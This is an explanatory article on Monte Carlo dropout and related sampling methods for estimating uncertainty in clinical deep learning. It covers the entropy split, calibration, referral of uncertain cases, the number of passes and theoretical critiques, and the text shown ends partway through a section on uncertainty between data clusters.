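# Sampling-based Bayesian approximations for uncertainty in clinical deep learning

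## What does sampling a network's weights add to a single prediction?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The weights then usually stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling-based Bayesian approximations instead run each input through the network several times, using a different plausible set of weights each time, and take the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Medical researchers are interested in these methods because clinical programs sometimes have to refer cases to a person, which requires some way of choosing the cases. The most common version in medicine is Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network during prediction, a technique normally used only in training.

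Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness, is a standard test case. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks on 35,126 retinal photographs to tell sight-threatening disease (moderate or worse) from mild disease or none. Suppose such a network outputs a 60% probability of sight-threatening disease for a new photograph. A clinician can't tell from that number alone whether the training data contained many similar borderline eyes, six in ten of them with the diagnosis, or hardly anything like this photograph. In the second case, 60% is only the value the fitted function happens to take there.

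A classifier's predicted probability comes from a softmax, the final step, which converts the network's raw scores, one per class, into positive numbers that sum to one. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0.405 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 60%, and a gap ten times as large gives it 98.3%. The formula does not depend on how many training images lay near the input. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) wrote that users often misread this output as the model's confidence, and they sketched a classifier that gives probability 1 to a point far outside its training data.

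*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, high confidence far from the training data is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks, a very common family. ReLU units pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function within each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the class scores grows steadily with the factor, and the softmax output for one class tends to 1. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, though Hein and colleagues note that the same construction can in principle produce confident predictions on images too.

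### Prior, posterior and the average over weights

The Bayesian remedy starts from the fact that a finite set of training images never singles out one weight setting. Before training, a prior distribution p(w) states how plausible each setting w is, usually favouring small weights. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the fit to the training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights once the training data have been taken into account. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights looks for the peak of this distribution and discards the rest. A full Bayesian prediction for a new input x keeps all of it:

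p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The predictive distribution is the average of the disease probabilities under every weight setting, weighted by the posterior. Averaging helps with unfamiliar inputs because weight settings that fit the training images equally well must give similar outputs on images like those but can disagree on others. Where they disagree, the average moves away from 0 and 1. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), reports later work that found that even a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer measurably reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks.

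Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a deep network, because it runs over millions of dimensions, the function inside it has no convenient closed form, and the denominator p(D) is itself an integral over all possible weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks, so a single centre and width cannot describe it. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method whose samples come from the true posterior if it runs long enough. To apply it to modern networks, they spread the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised chips.

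Practical methods therefore draw S weight settings from some cheaper stand-in for the posterior and take a plain average:

p̄(y | x) = (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

Each term requires one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network. The formula is approximate because it uses a finite number of samples, S, and draws them from a stand-in for the posterior. More passes reduce the error from using a finite S, but not the error from a stand-in that resembles the posterior poorly. Most of the debate over these methods concerns the choice of stand-in.

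### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred photograph or an eye on the border between mild and moderate disease. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. A training set with few cases of bleeding into the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, leaves epistemic uncertainty about the next such case.

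The usual way to estimate both relies on entropy. For a disease probability p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p is 0.5. The entropy of the averaged probability is the predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, and it splits exactly:

predictive entropy = mean entropy of the samples + mutual information

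The mean entropy is the aleatoric estimate, and it is high when the individual passes give uncertain predictions. Mutual information, the remainder of the predictive entropy, is the epistemic estimate and comes from disagreement between the weight samples. It equals the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it is never negative and is zero only when every pass gives the same predicted probabilities.

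Take two patients and five passes each.

| Pass | Patient A: probability | Patient A: entropy | Patient B: probability | Patient B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.99 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.16 | 0.440 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.60 | 0.396 |

Both averages are 0.6, so both patients have a predictive entropy of 0.673 nats. For patient A, the mean entropy is also 0.673, so the mutual information is 0. For patient B, the mean entropy is 0.396, which leaves a mutual information of 0.277. The averaged output alone would not show this difference.

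A 2026 tutorial from the medical-imaging group CREATIS-MYRIAD describes how a clinic might use such results. High aleatoric uncertainty, patient A's pattern, indicates that the case is hard and the input ambiguous, so the clinician can order another test. High epistemic uncertainty, patient B's pattern, indicates that the model may fail on this input, so the clinician should not rely on the prediction, and the image is worth adding to the training set.

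Five passes also give only a rough estimate of patient B's average. If the passes are independent draws, the standard error of that 60% is about 17 percentage points, and with the same spread it would still be about 5 points after fifty passes. With few samples, the estimate of mutual information is also too low on average, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, and the shortfall shrinks as the number of samples grows.

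### Whether the two parts are really separate

Many researchers doubt that the two terms of the split measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, though the arithmetic is not disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and input features the designer chose.

Some of the doubt comes from experiments. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are also scarcer in the training data, but the unavoidable part was 0.45 or less under a related decomposition. *Not Just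 How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that correlation is the wrong test, because sound estimates would also correlate on data where the two uncertainties coincide. It proposes checking whether each estimate stays the same when the other true uncertainty changes. That test is no easier to pass. In the paper, a pretrained network's epistemic estimate correlated with the true aleatoric uncertainty at 0.985 in absolute value, compared with 0.312 for a network trained from scratch.

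Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also object that mutual information does not peak when ignorance is complete, as a measure of ignorance should. If the sampled probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the usual picture of complete ignorance, mutual information is 0.193 nats, less than patient B's. If half the samples are exactly 0 and half exactly 1, it reaches its maximum of 0.693, although only two possibilities remain. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, trace the dispute to rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty. The maximum is in the right place if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, but not if it means how many models remain plausible. Other researchers consider only the distance from the training data.

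Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise the objection most directly relevant to clinical use, which is that weight samples can agree because they share the same error. They trained an ensemble on synthetic data with a continuous outcome. The ensemble had not yet learned a difficult stretch of the true curve, where the real noise was close to zero. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was too high, because the noise term absorbed the model's error, while its epistemic estimate stayed low. Patient A's five identical answers could also reflect a shared error. Even when mutual information is zero, more training data could change the 60%.

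Using only a few passes also restricts the estimates mathematically. If each of five passes gives either 0 or 1, mutual information can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats, for splits of five to none, four to one and three to two. Christensen and colleagues show that such gaps occur only where the aleatoric estimate is at most ln 2 divided by the number of samples, which is 0.14 nats for five passes. Patient B's aleatoric estimate of 0.396 nats is above this limit, but a photograph that every pass classifies confidently falls below it, and there the aleatoric and epistemic estimates cannot vary independently. Christensen and colleagues also trained networks of 4 to 41 million parameters on small standard image sets. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, even though accuracy improved.

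*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (July 2026) partly defends the entropy split. It derives both terms from the expected loss under the model's own probabilities and links them to standard quantities in learning theory. The derivation also contains a term for the gap between the model's probabilities and the real world, which can't be computed from the model alone. This fits the finding on shared error fairly well, because the entropy split coherently describes the spread within the model but doesn't cover shared error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) had already proposed starting with the decision at stake and its loss, then asking how much new data could be expected to reduce that loss.

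A clinic can therefore be more confident that Patient B's average is fragile than that Patient A's case is "inherently ambiguous". Whichever definition is used, plausible weight settings still gave Patient B answers from 16% to 99%. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a comparison on optical pulse signals, likewise advises considering the correlation between the estimates before using them to inform a diagnosis.

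### Judging an uncertainty score by its use

Researchers can test an uncertainty score without settling what it measures. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so of the photographs given a 60% probability of disease, about 60 in 100 should show it. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gaps between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Calibration concerns groups, so a perfectly calibrated model could still give patients A and B the same 60%.

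The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers can use AUC to evaluate disease probabilities, or to evaluate uncertainty scores if they count wrong predictions as the positive cases.

In selective prediction, the model decides the cases it is more certain about and refers the rest to a clinician. The referral rate is the share of cases it refers. Leibig and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs in 2017, and Band and colleagues later turned it into a benchmark. At a referral rate of 20%, the benchmark removes the 200 most uncertain photographs out of 1,000 and scores the model on the remaining 800. Band and colleagues rank the photographs by predictive entropy because either kind of uncertainty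 can lead to an error. Patients A and B would therefore get the same rank, and the split between the two kinds of uncertainty would matter only for what the clinician does next.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Band and colleagues created such a shift by training on photographs from the United States and testing on photographs from India, which came from a different patient population and different cameras.

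### The main rival, and the case for sampling

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple non-Bayesian alternative to sampling. A developer trains several networks separately from different random starts and averages their predictions. The entropy split applies unchanged, with the networks in place of the weight samples. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which require five times the training, memory and storage of one. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard in the field, so the practical question about any sampling method is how much of an ensemble's benefit it provides with fewer resources.

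Proponents of sampling argue that it provides uncertainty estimates with little extra work. Gal and Ghahramani held that networks trained with dropout already contain information about their uncertainty, which users had been discarding. Recovering it requires no change to the model or its training, only several passes and a record of the results. With enough hardware, the passes can run in parallel without adding delay. Uncertain inputs can then go to a person. Their examples were a post office sorting letters by postal code and a nuclear power plant. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, argue that good uncertainty estimates let clinicians concentrate on ambiguous predictions, but report that such use is not yet common in practice. For a hospital that already runs a network with dropout layers, sampling offers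 a signal for when to call a clinician. It requires a few lines of code, and the hospital has one model to train and maintain instead of five.

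## How does Monte Carlo dropout turn one trained network into many?

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorise its training examples. At each training step, the software sets the outputs of randomly selected units to zero, so no unit can depend on particular others. Monte Carlo dropout also zeroes random units at prediction time. A layer of 500 units allows 2⁵⁰⁰ different selections, and each defines a slightly different network that uses the same stored weights.

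### The procedure

1. Train the network with dropout and with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
2. At prediction time, keep dropout on at the rate used in training.
3. Run the same input through the network T times. Draw a fresh random mask, the list of units to keep and drop, for each pass.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
5. Report an uncertainty with it. For a continuous output such as a tumour's volume, this is the standard deviation of the passes. For class probabilities, it can be the standard deviation, the predictive entropy or the mutual information.

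Software usually divides the surviving outputs by p, the probability of keeping a unit, so that the expected total stays the same. Suppose the last layer of a retinal network has four units, which add 0.8, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.6 to the score for sight-threatening disease. Their total, 0.4, corresponds to a probability of 60%. With p = 0.5, each surviving contribution doubles. A mask that keeps only the two positive units gives a score of 2.6 and a probability of 93%, while one that keeps only the two negative units gives −1.8 and 14%. If three more masks give 73%, 45% and 60%, the five passes average 57%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

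Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the effect on a handwritten digit 1, which they rotated in steps and passed through a network 100 times at each angle. The network labelled the upright images 1, the intermediate ones 5 and the most rotated ones 7. For the intermediate images, the probabilities from individual passes varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Why random masks might approximate a posterior

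Monte Carlo dropout needs no theory to run. Gal and Ghahramani contributed the argument that the dropout masks are draws from an approximate posterior, and that ordinary dropout training fits this approximation.

Their target is the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions: for any finite set of inputs, the function's values follow a joint normal distribution. A covariance function specifies how closely the values at two inputs x and x′ go together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such random function into the next, much as a network passes signals from layer to layer. Gal and Ghahramani chose the covariance function

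k(x, x′) = ∫ p(w) p(b) σ(wᵀx + b) σ(wᵀx′ + b) dw db

Here σ is the network's nonlinear function, such as ReLU, w is a vector of random weights, and b is a random offset, or bias. Replacing the integral with an average over K random draws produces a hidden layer of K units. The deep Gaussian process then becomes a network with random weights, and the task is to approximate the posterior over those weights.

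The approximation, q, generates each weight matrix as

W = M · diag(z), with each zⱼ drawn from Bernoulli(p)

M is a matrix of trained weights. Each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and diag(z) is a matrix with these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying M on the right by diag(z) sets column j of M to zero whenever zⱼ is 0, which has the same effect as switching off unit j. In this derivation p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is 1 − p. Many software libraries and some papers use p for the dropout rate.

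Variational inference then adjusts M to bring q as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising an expression that does not contain the posterior:

−∫ q(W) log p(Y | X, W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels and p(W) is the prior. The integral measures how badly the masked networks fit the data on average. A single random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and dropout training draws exactly such a mask. The KL term keeps the weights near the prior, and it reduces approximately to a penalty on the squared entries of M. After division by a constant, the objective for N training examples is

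(1/N) Σ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + Σ (p l² / 2τN) ‖Mᵢ‖²

plus a similar penalty on the biases. E is the training loss, which for a continuous output is half the squared error between the label yₙ and the masked network's output ŷₙ. The second sum runs over the layers i. The prior length-scale, l, expresses how quickly the developer expects the function to vary, and a short one permits larger weights. The precision, τ, is the inverse of the variance of the noise in the labels. Ordinary dropout training minimises the same expression, with a weight-decay strength λ in place of p l² / 2τN. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted q.

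The reduction to a simple penalty depends on approximations. A distribution that puts weights at exactly zero diverges infinitely from a smooth prior. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani therefore give each weight a normal spread too narrow for a computer to distinguish from zero, and they use an approximation that holds for layers with many units. Critics have since disputed whether the result should count as Bayesian.

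### The predictive mean and variance

The predictive mean, ȳ, is the plain average of the T outputs ŷₜ. For a single continuous output, the predictive variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

The last two terms together are the variance of the passes, and 1/τ is the noise variance. Matching the two training objectives gives the precision:

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

A network that estimates bone age in years from hand X-rays, trained on 1,000 images with p = 0.9, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, has a τ of 4.5 and so a noise variance, 1/τ, of 0.22. If the predictions for one child have a standard deviation of 0.3 years across passes, their variance is 0.09. Adding the noise variance gives 0.31, so the standard deviation to report is 0.56 years. Leaving out the noise variance would nearly halve the reported standard deviation.

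The noise term is the same for every patient, so it widens all the intervals without changing which patients look most uncertain. A blurred X-ray gets the same noise term as a sharp one unless the developer adds an output that predicts the noise for each image. In their experiments, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that best predicted held-out data, then used the formula to set the weight decay. Classifiers don't need a noise term because their output is already a probability.

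### Dropout rate and placement

The developer also has to choose the dropout rate, and this choice goes a long way towards determining how large the uncertainty is. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for the simplest possible case, a single linear layer of K weights trained to output the average label ȳ. With r for the dropout rate, the variance of the passes after training is

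K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K(1 − r) + r)²

With 500 weights and an average label of 10, a dropout rate of 0.2 gives a variance of 0.050 and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.199, about four times as much. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or the noise in the labels. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such layers at a rate of 0.2, increasing the labels' standard deviation tenfold raised the measured variance only from 0.058 to 0.076. The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value, so a network that estimates tumour volumes could produce higher uncertainty estimates for large tumours simply because they are large.

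In a small test on atmospheric carbon dioxide data, Gal and Ghahramani found that networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended training with almost indistinguishable uncertainty, as if the weights had adjusted to compensate. Later results on medical images don't support relying on such compensation. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MRI scans from 1,466 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, to outline the tumour and predict its grade and two genetic markers. Across nine dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6, predictive entropy and both of its components generally rose with the rate.

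Predictions for the same patients can thus look more or less uncertain depending on the dropout rate, so developers need an outside criterion for choosing it, usually calibration. In the glioma study, the expected calibration error was lowest at a rate of 0.25 for tumour grade and one genetic marker, and at 0.2 for the other marker. Since 0.2 was the lowest rate tested, a lower one might have done better. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, searched automatically over the dropout rate and other settings, with a training loss that also penalised entropy. On synthetic data with little noise, one search algorithm reduced the calibration error from 7.2% to 3.4%, though the new loss alone accounted for almost half of the gain. With more noise, the same algorithm reduced the error only from 9.5% to 8.2%.

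The placement of dropout also matters. The derivation calls for dropout before every weight layer, whereas image networks have traditionally used it only near the output. Gal and Ghahramani interpret such networks as Bayesian in the layers with dropout, with ordinary single estimates of the weights in the others. More dropout layers also increase the spread of predictions, as *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found for a network that predicts radiation dose in proton therapy. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because the uncertainty depends most on output size when dropout comes just before the last linear layer. They also found that a network trained on a constant function could set its weights to zero and store the constant in its final bias, which dropout doesn't affect,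 so every pass gave the same answer even though the labels were noisy.

In a current example from medicine, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) placed dropout after every residual block, the repeating unit of their image networks (*Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*). They chose the rates empirically and with reference to earlier work, using 0.2 for eye disease in premature babies and for knee osteoarthritis, and 0.1 for breast density.

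Even with a well-chosen dropout rate, the raw uncertainty values are hard to interpret on their own. Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated and that its scale can differ between datasets. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most cases have values between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have values between 10 and 15. They recommend converting each value to a percentile among the training cases.

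### How many passes are enough?

The standard deviation of T passes is itself an estimate, and it changes if someone repeats the T passes with new masks. For independent, normally distributed outputs, its relative standard error is approximately

1 / √(2(T − 1))

The relative error in the estimated standard deviation across passes is 35% for five passes and 16% for 20. Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. The average needs far fewer passes to reach the same relative error. If the passes average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 20 passes give the average to within about 2% of its value, but the standard deviation only to within 16%.

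That imprecision can change which patients a clinic refers. If the true standard deviations for two patients are 10 and 12 percentage points, then by the same approximation, 20 passes would rank the two in the wrong order about one time in five, and 100 passes about one time in 28.

Two studies measured how the number of passes affects the correlation between uncertainty and error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that stand in for engineering simulations, comparing uncertainty with error at each point of the airflow around a wing section. *CheXmask-U* (2025) made the comparison for anatomical landmarks on chest X-rays, with two experts' annotations as the reference. The table shows the correlations, using the first expert's annotations for the X-rays.

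| Passes | Relative error of the standard deviation (formula) | Correlation with error, airflow (Tangsali and colleagues) | Correlation with error, chest X-rays (*CheXmask-U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.570 | – |
| 10 | 24% | 0.623 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.645 | – |
| 25 | 14% | – | 0.54 |
| 40 | 11% | 0.658 | – |
| 50 | 10% | – | 0.59 |
| 100 | 7% | – | 0.59 |
| 200 | 5% | – | 0.59 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen passes. *CheXmask-U* describes the correlation as levelling off well before 50 passes, but for dropout it was still rising between 25 and 50. Beyond 50, extra passes added running time but almost no benefit. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of methods for two-class problems, used 200 passes and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

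Recent medical studies fall in the same range. Hoebel and colleagues used 50 passes. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried 10 to 100 and chose 30, because the average uncertainty across patients stopped changing at about 20 to 30. A stable average shows that small samples' tendency to underestimate uncertainty has mostly gone, but it is a weak test of random errors for individual patients, which largely cancel in an average over a test set of 236. At 30 passes, the formula still gives an error of 13% for a single patient's standard deviation. A better check before deployment would be to run the procedure twice with different masks and count how many patients cross the referral threshold between runs.

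*Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes estimating the same quantities with less computation. Running more forward passes cannot correct a badly chosen dropout rate.

### Learning the dropout rate

Tuning dropout rates by hand takes a lot of compute, because each candidate requires a new training run and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) introduced a way to learn each layer's rate during training, along with the network's weights.

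Learning the dropout rate requires an objective that rewards good uncertainty as well as accuracy, and the KL term in the original derivation provides this. That term includes the entropy of the dropout mask, which depends only on the dropout rate, so earlier work with fixed rates could ignore it. The entropy term pushes a learned rate towards 0.5, more strongly in layers with more units, while fitting the data pushes it towards zero. The objective divides the entropy term by the number of training examples, so the fit to the data matters more as examples are added, and the uncertainty can shrink in a way that a fixed rate does not allow.

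The remaining obstacle is that training adjusts parameters by small steps along a gradient, and a unit that is either on or off has no useful gradient with respect to the rate. Gal and colleagues replaced the switch with a steep but smooth function:

d = sigmoid((ln(r / (1 − r)) + ln(u / (1 − u))) / t)

The sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number drawn evenly from that range, and the temperature t, set to 0.1, controls the steepness. A unit with d near 1 is almost entirely off. With r = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a d of nearly 0, and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997. d crosses 0.5 at u = 0.8, so the unit switches off in about 20% of draws, matching r.

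On synthetic data, the dropout rates learned by concrete dropout were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. In a road-scene segmentation test, concrete dropout scored 67.4 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 67.2 for a hand-tuned network that used sampling, and was better calibrated. On nine small regression datasets, however, it predicted held-out data only about as well as hand-tuned dropout on average, and only after an additional step to fit the noise level.

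Learned dropout rates don't guarantee uncertainty of the right size either. Tangsali and colleagues used concrete dropout to predict pressure and friction on car bodies. Their 95% intervals contained only 51% of the true values. Part of the shortfall is to be expected, because the intervals reflected the spread of the passes but not the remaining error. Multiplying the standard deviations by factors of 3.6 to 5.0, fitted on separate cars of the same body style, raised the coverage to 94.8%. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to make a similar correction.

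### Networks trained without dropout

The derivation justifies applying dropout masks at prediction time only if training has fitted M to work under them. Many existing medical networks have no dropout layers, so adding them only at prediction time falls outside the derivation. Removing units from such a network may break its computation, and the spread of its predictions then measures how sensitive it is to losing units it was trained to rely on.

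Developers can partly compensate with labelled data. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes choosing the dropout rate after training, using the value that makes the correct labels most probable. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compared dropout added after training with dropout used throughout, on regression problems that included counting people in crowds. It found that dropout added afterwards could compete only if the uncertainty was suitably rescaled. The support for adding dropout afterwards is therefore empirical, and a developer would have to test it again on each network.

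A programming error can also spoil the method in a network that was trained with dropout. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training and stored averages during prediction. In PyTorch, a common programming library, a single command puts the whole model into training mode, which turns on dropout but also makes batch normalisation use the current batch. One patient's result then depends on which other patients are in the batch, and each pass changes the stored averages, so the model drifts with use. Leaving the whole model in prediction mode keeps dropout off, so all T passes are identical and every patient appears to have no epistemic uncertainty. The correct procedure is to put the model into prediction mode and then switch only the dropout layers back on.

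## Does disagreement under dropout measure what the model does not know?

Correct code makes the passes differ, but their disagreement may not reflect epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should be low where the model has seen plenty of data, higher where it has seen little, and shrink as data accumulate. A true posterior has these properties, and Gal and Ghahramani wrote in their appendix that they would expect model uncertainty to increase for an image far from the training data. Critics dispute that dropout behaves this way, with arguments about both the distribution over weights and the predictions themselves.

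### A posterior made of fixed points

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) examines the distribution that the masks produce. It gives every weight its own on-off switch, so a network with P weights has 2ᴾ possible masks. Each mask corresponds to one exact setting of the weights, and dropout puts all its probability on those settings. Ordinary dropout switches off whole units, which leaves fewer possible settings.

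Suppose training gives two weights the values 1.2 and −0.8, and dropout keeps each with probability 0.9. The approximate posterior then consists of four points: (1.2, −0.8) with probability 81%, (1.2, 0) and (0, −0.8) with 9% each, and (0, 0) with 1%. The data influence only the two trained values, and the four probabilities depend only on the dropout rate. Even if the data constrain the first weight to within 0.01 of 1.2, dropout still sets it to zero in one pass out of ten on average.

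A distribution like this has several peaks even when the true posterior has only one, which Le Folgoc and colleagues call a design artefact. It also can't represent the many peaks of a real network's posterior, because every point comes from the same trained solution. Gillis and Trappenberg link this concentration around one solution to dropout's tendency to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

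Le Folgoc and colleagues then tried a regression problem in which the true function was a sum of ten evenly spaced bumps, each multiplied by a weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. The observations had noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which the methods were given. The model could therefore represent the truth exactly, and its posterior had a simple formula. Dropout produced 2¹⁰ = 1,024 weight settings, none of which matched the ten true weights, so it gave the true model probability zero. The KL divergence between the true posterior and the dropout approximation was infinite, as it was for a single trained network. For approximations based on normal distributions, it ranged from 0.8 to 4.2.

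The zero is weak evidence against dropout, because any finite set of points would almost certainly fail the same test, including 1,024 perfect draws from the true posterior or the five networks of a deep ensemble. A normal distribution also gives any single setting zero probability, and it passes only because its density there is positive. A more serious problem is that the masks put the dropout points where weights are zero, whether or not zero is plausible.

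Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout changes the model instead of approximating the original one. In the changed model, each weight has a switch, and the prior gives each switch a fixed probability of being off. This sparsity-inducing prior favours networks in which some weights are exactly zero. A full Bayesian treatment would use the data to update the switches too, so a weight clearly needed to fit the data would almost always be on. Dropout instead keeps a single best estimate of the weights and draws the switches from the unchanged prior. On this reading, the passes disagree because of an assumption the developer made before training.

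Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) had already proved a related result in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread across dropout passes don't change either. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because each copy would count as a new observation. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", and it assumes a fixed weight decay, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula makes weight decay depend on the number of examples. Even with that formula, the masks remain just as random unless the developer also changes the dropout rate.

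Ghahramani himself helped to identify a flaw in the theory. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) showed that the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the true posterior is undefined, so dropout training is not standard variational inference. It also showed that the repairs in the original derivation lead to a single limiting objective, which it named the Quasi-KL divergence. When this objective was used to approximate a normal distribution with another that had fewer dimensions, the best fit was the solution of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. An approximation can therefore leave out most of the weight space and still preserve important structure. *Bayesian Dropout* (Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt, 2015) justifies dropout differently, as optimal inference under constraints.

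Whether dropout counts as Bayesian thus depends partly on the definition. A better defence of dropout is that clinicians see only predictions, and a crude distribution over millions of weights could still produce a good distribution over predictions. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) argues this for another simple approximation. If we accept this defence, we should judge dropout by its predictions, which have problems of their own.

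### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Suppose a network predicts a laboratory value from age, and its training data contain only patients around 25 and around 75. Many curves fit both groups but differ at age 50, so the uncertainty should be higher there. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proved that some dropout networks cannot produce this pattern.

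Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs. In such a network, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, which means that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If the standard deviation is 0.2 at ages 25 and 75, it is at most 0.2 at age 50. The proof starts from the formula

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

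Here aᵢ(x) is the signal entering hidden unit i, a linear function of the input. The mask makes the output weight wᵢ random, and b is the output bias. Each squared term is zero on one side of a threshold and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex terms with non-negative multipliers is also convex.

The formula assumes the masks are independent, because correlated weights would add terms that could be negative. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain that weights must be correlated for predictions to fit both groups and still vary at age 50, because changes in some weights have to offset changes in others. Independent weights don't offset one another, so any extra variation at age 50 also disturbs the fit at 25 and 75.

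A fully factorised Gaussian approximation, which gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, has a similar limit. On certain line segments, including those through the origin, the variance at any point closer to the origin than either end cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.2 at both ends, it can be at most about 0.28 at such a point. Better training cannot remove either limit, because both follow from the form of the approximation.

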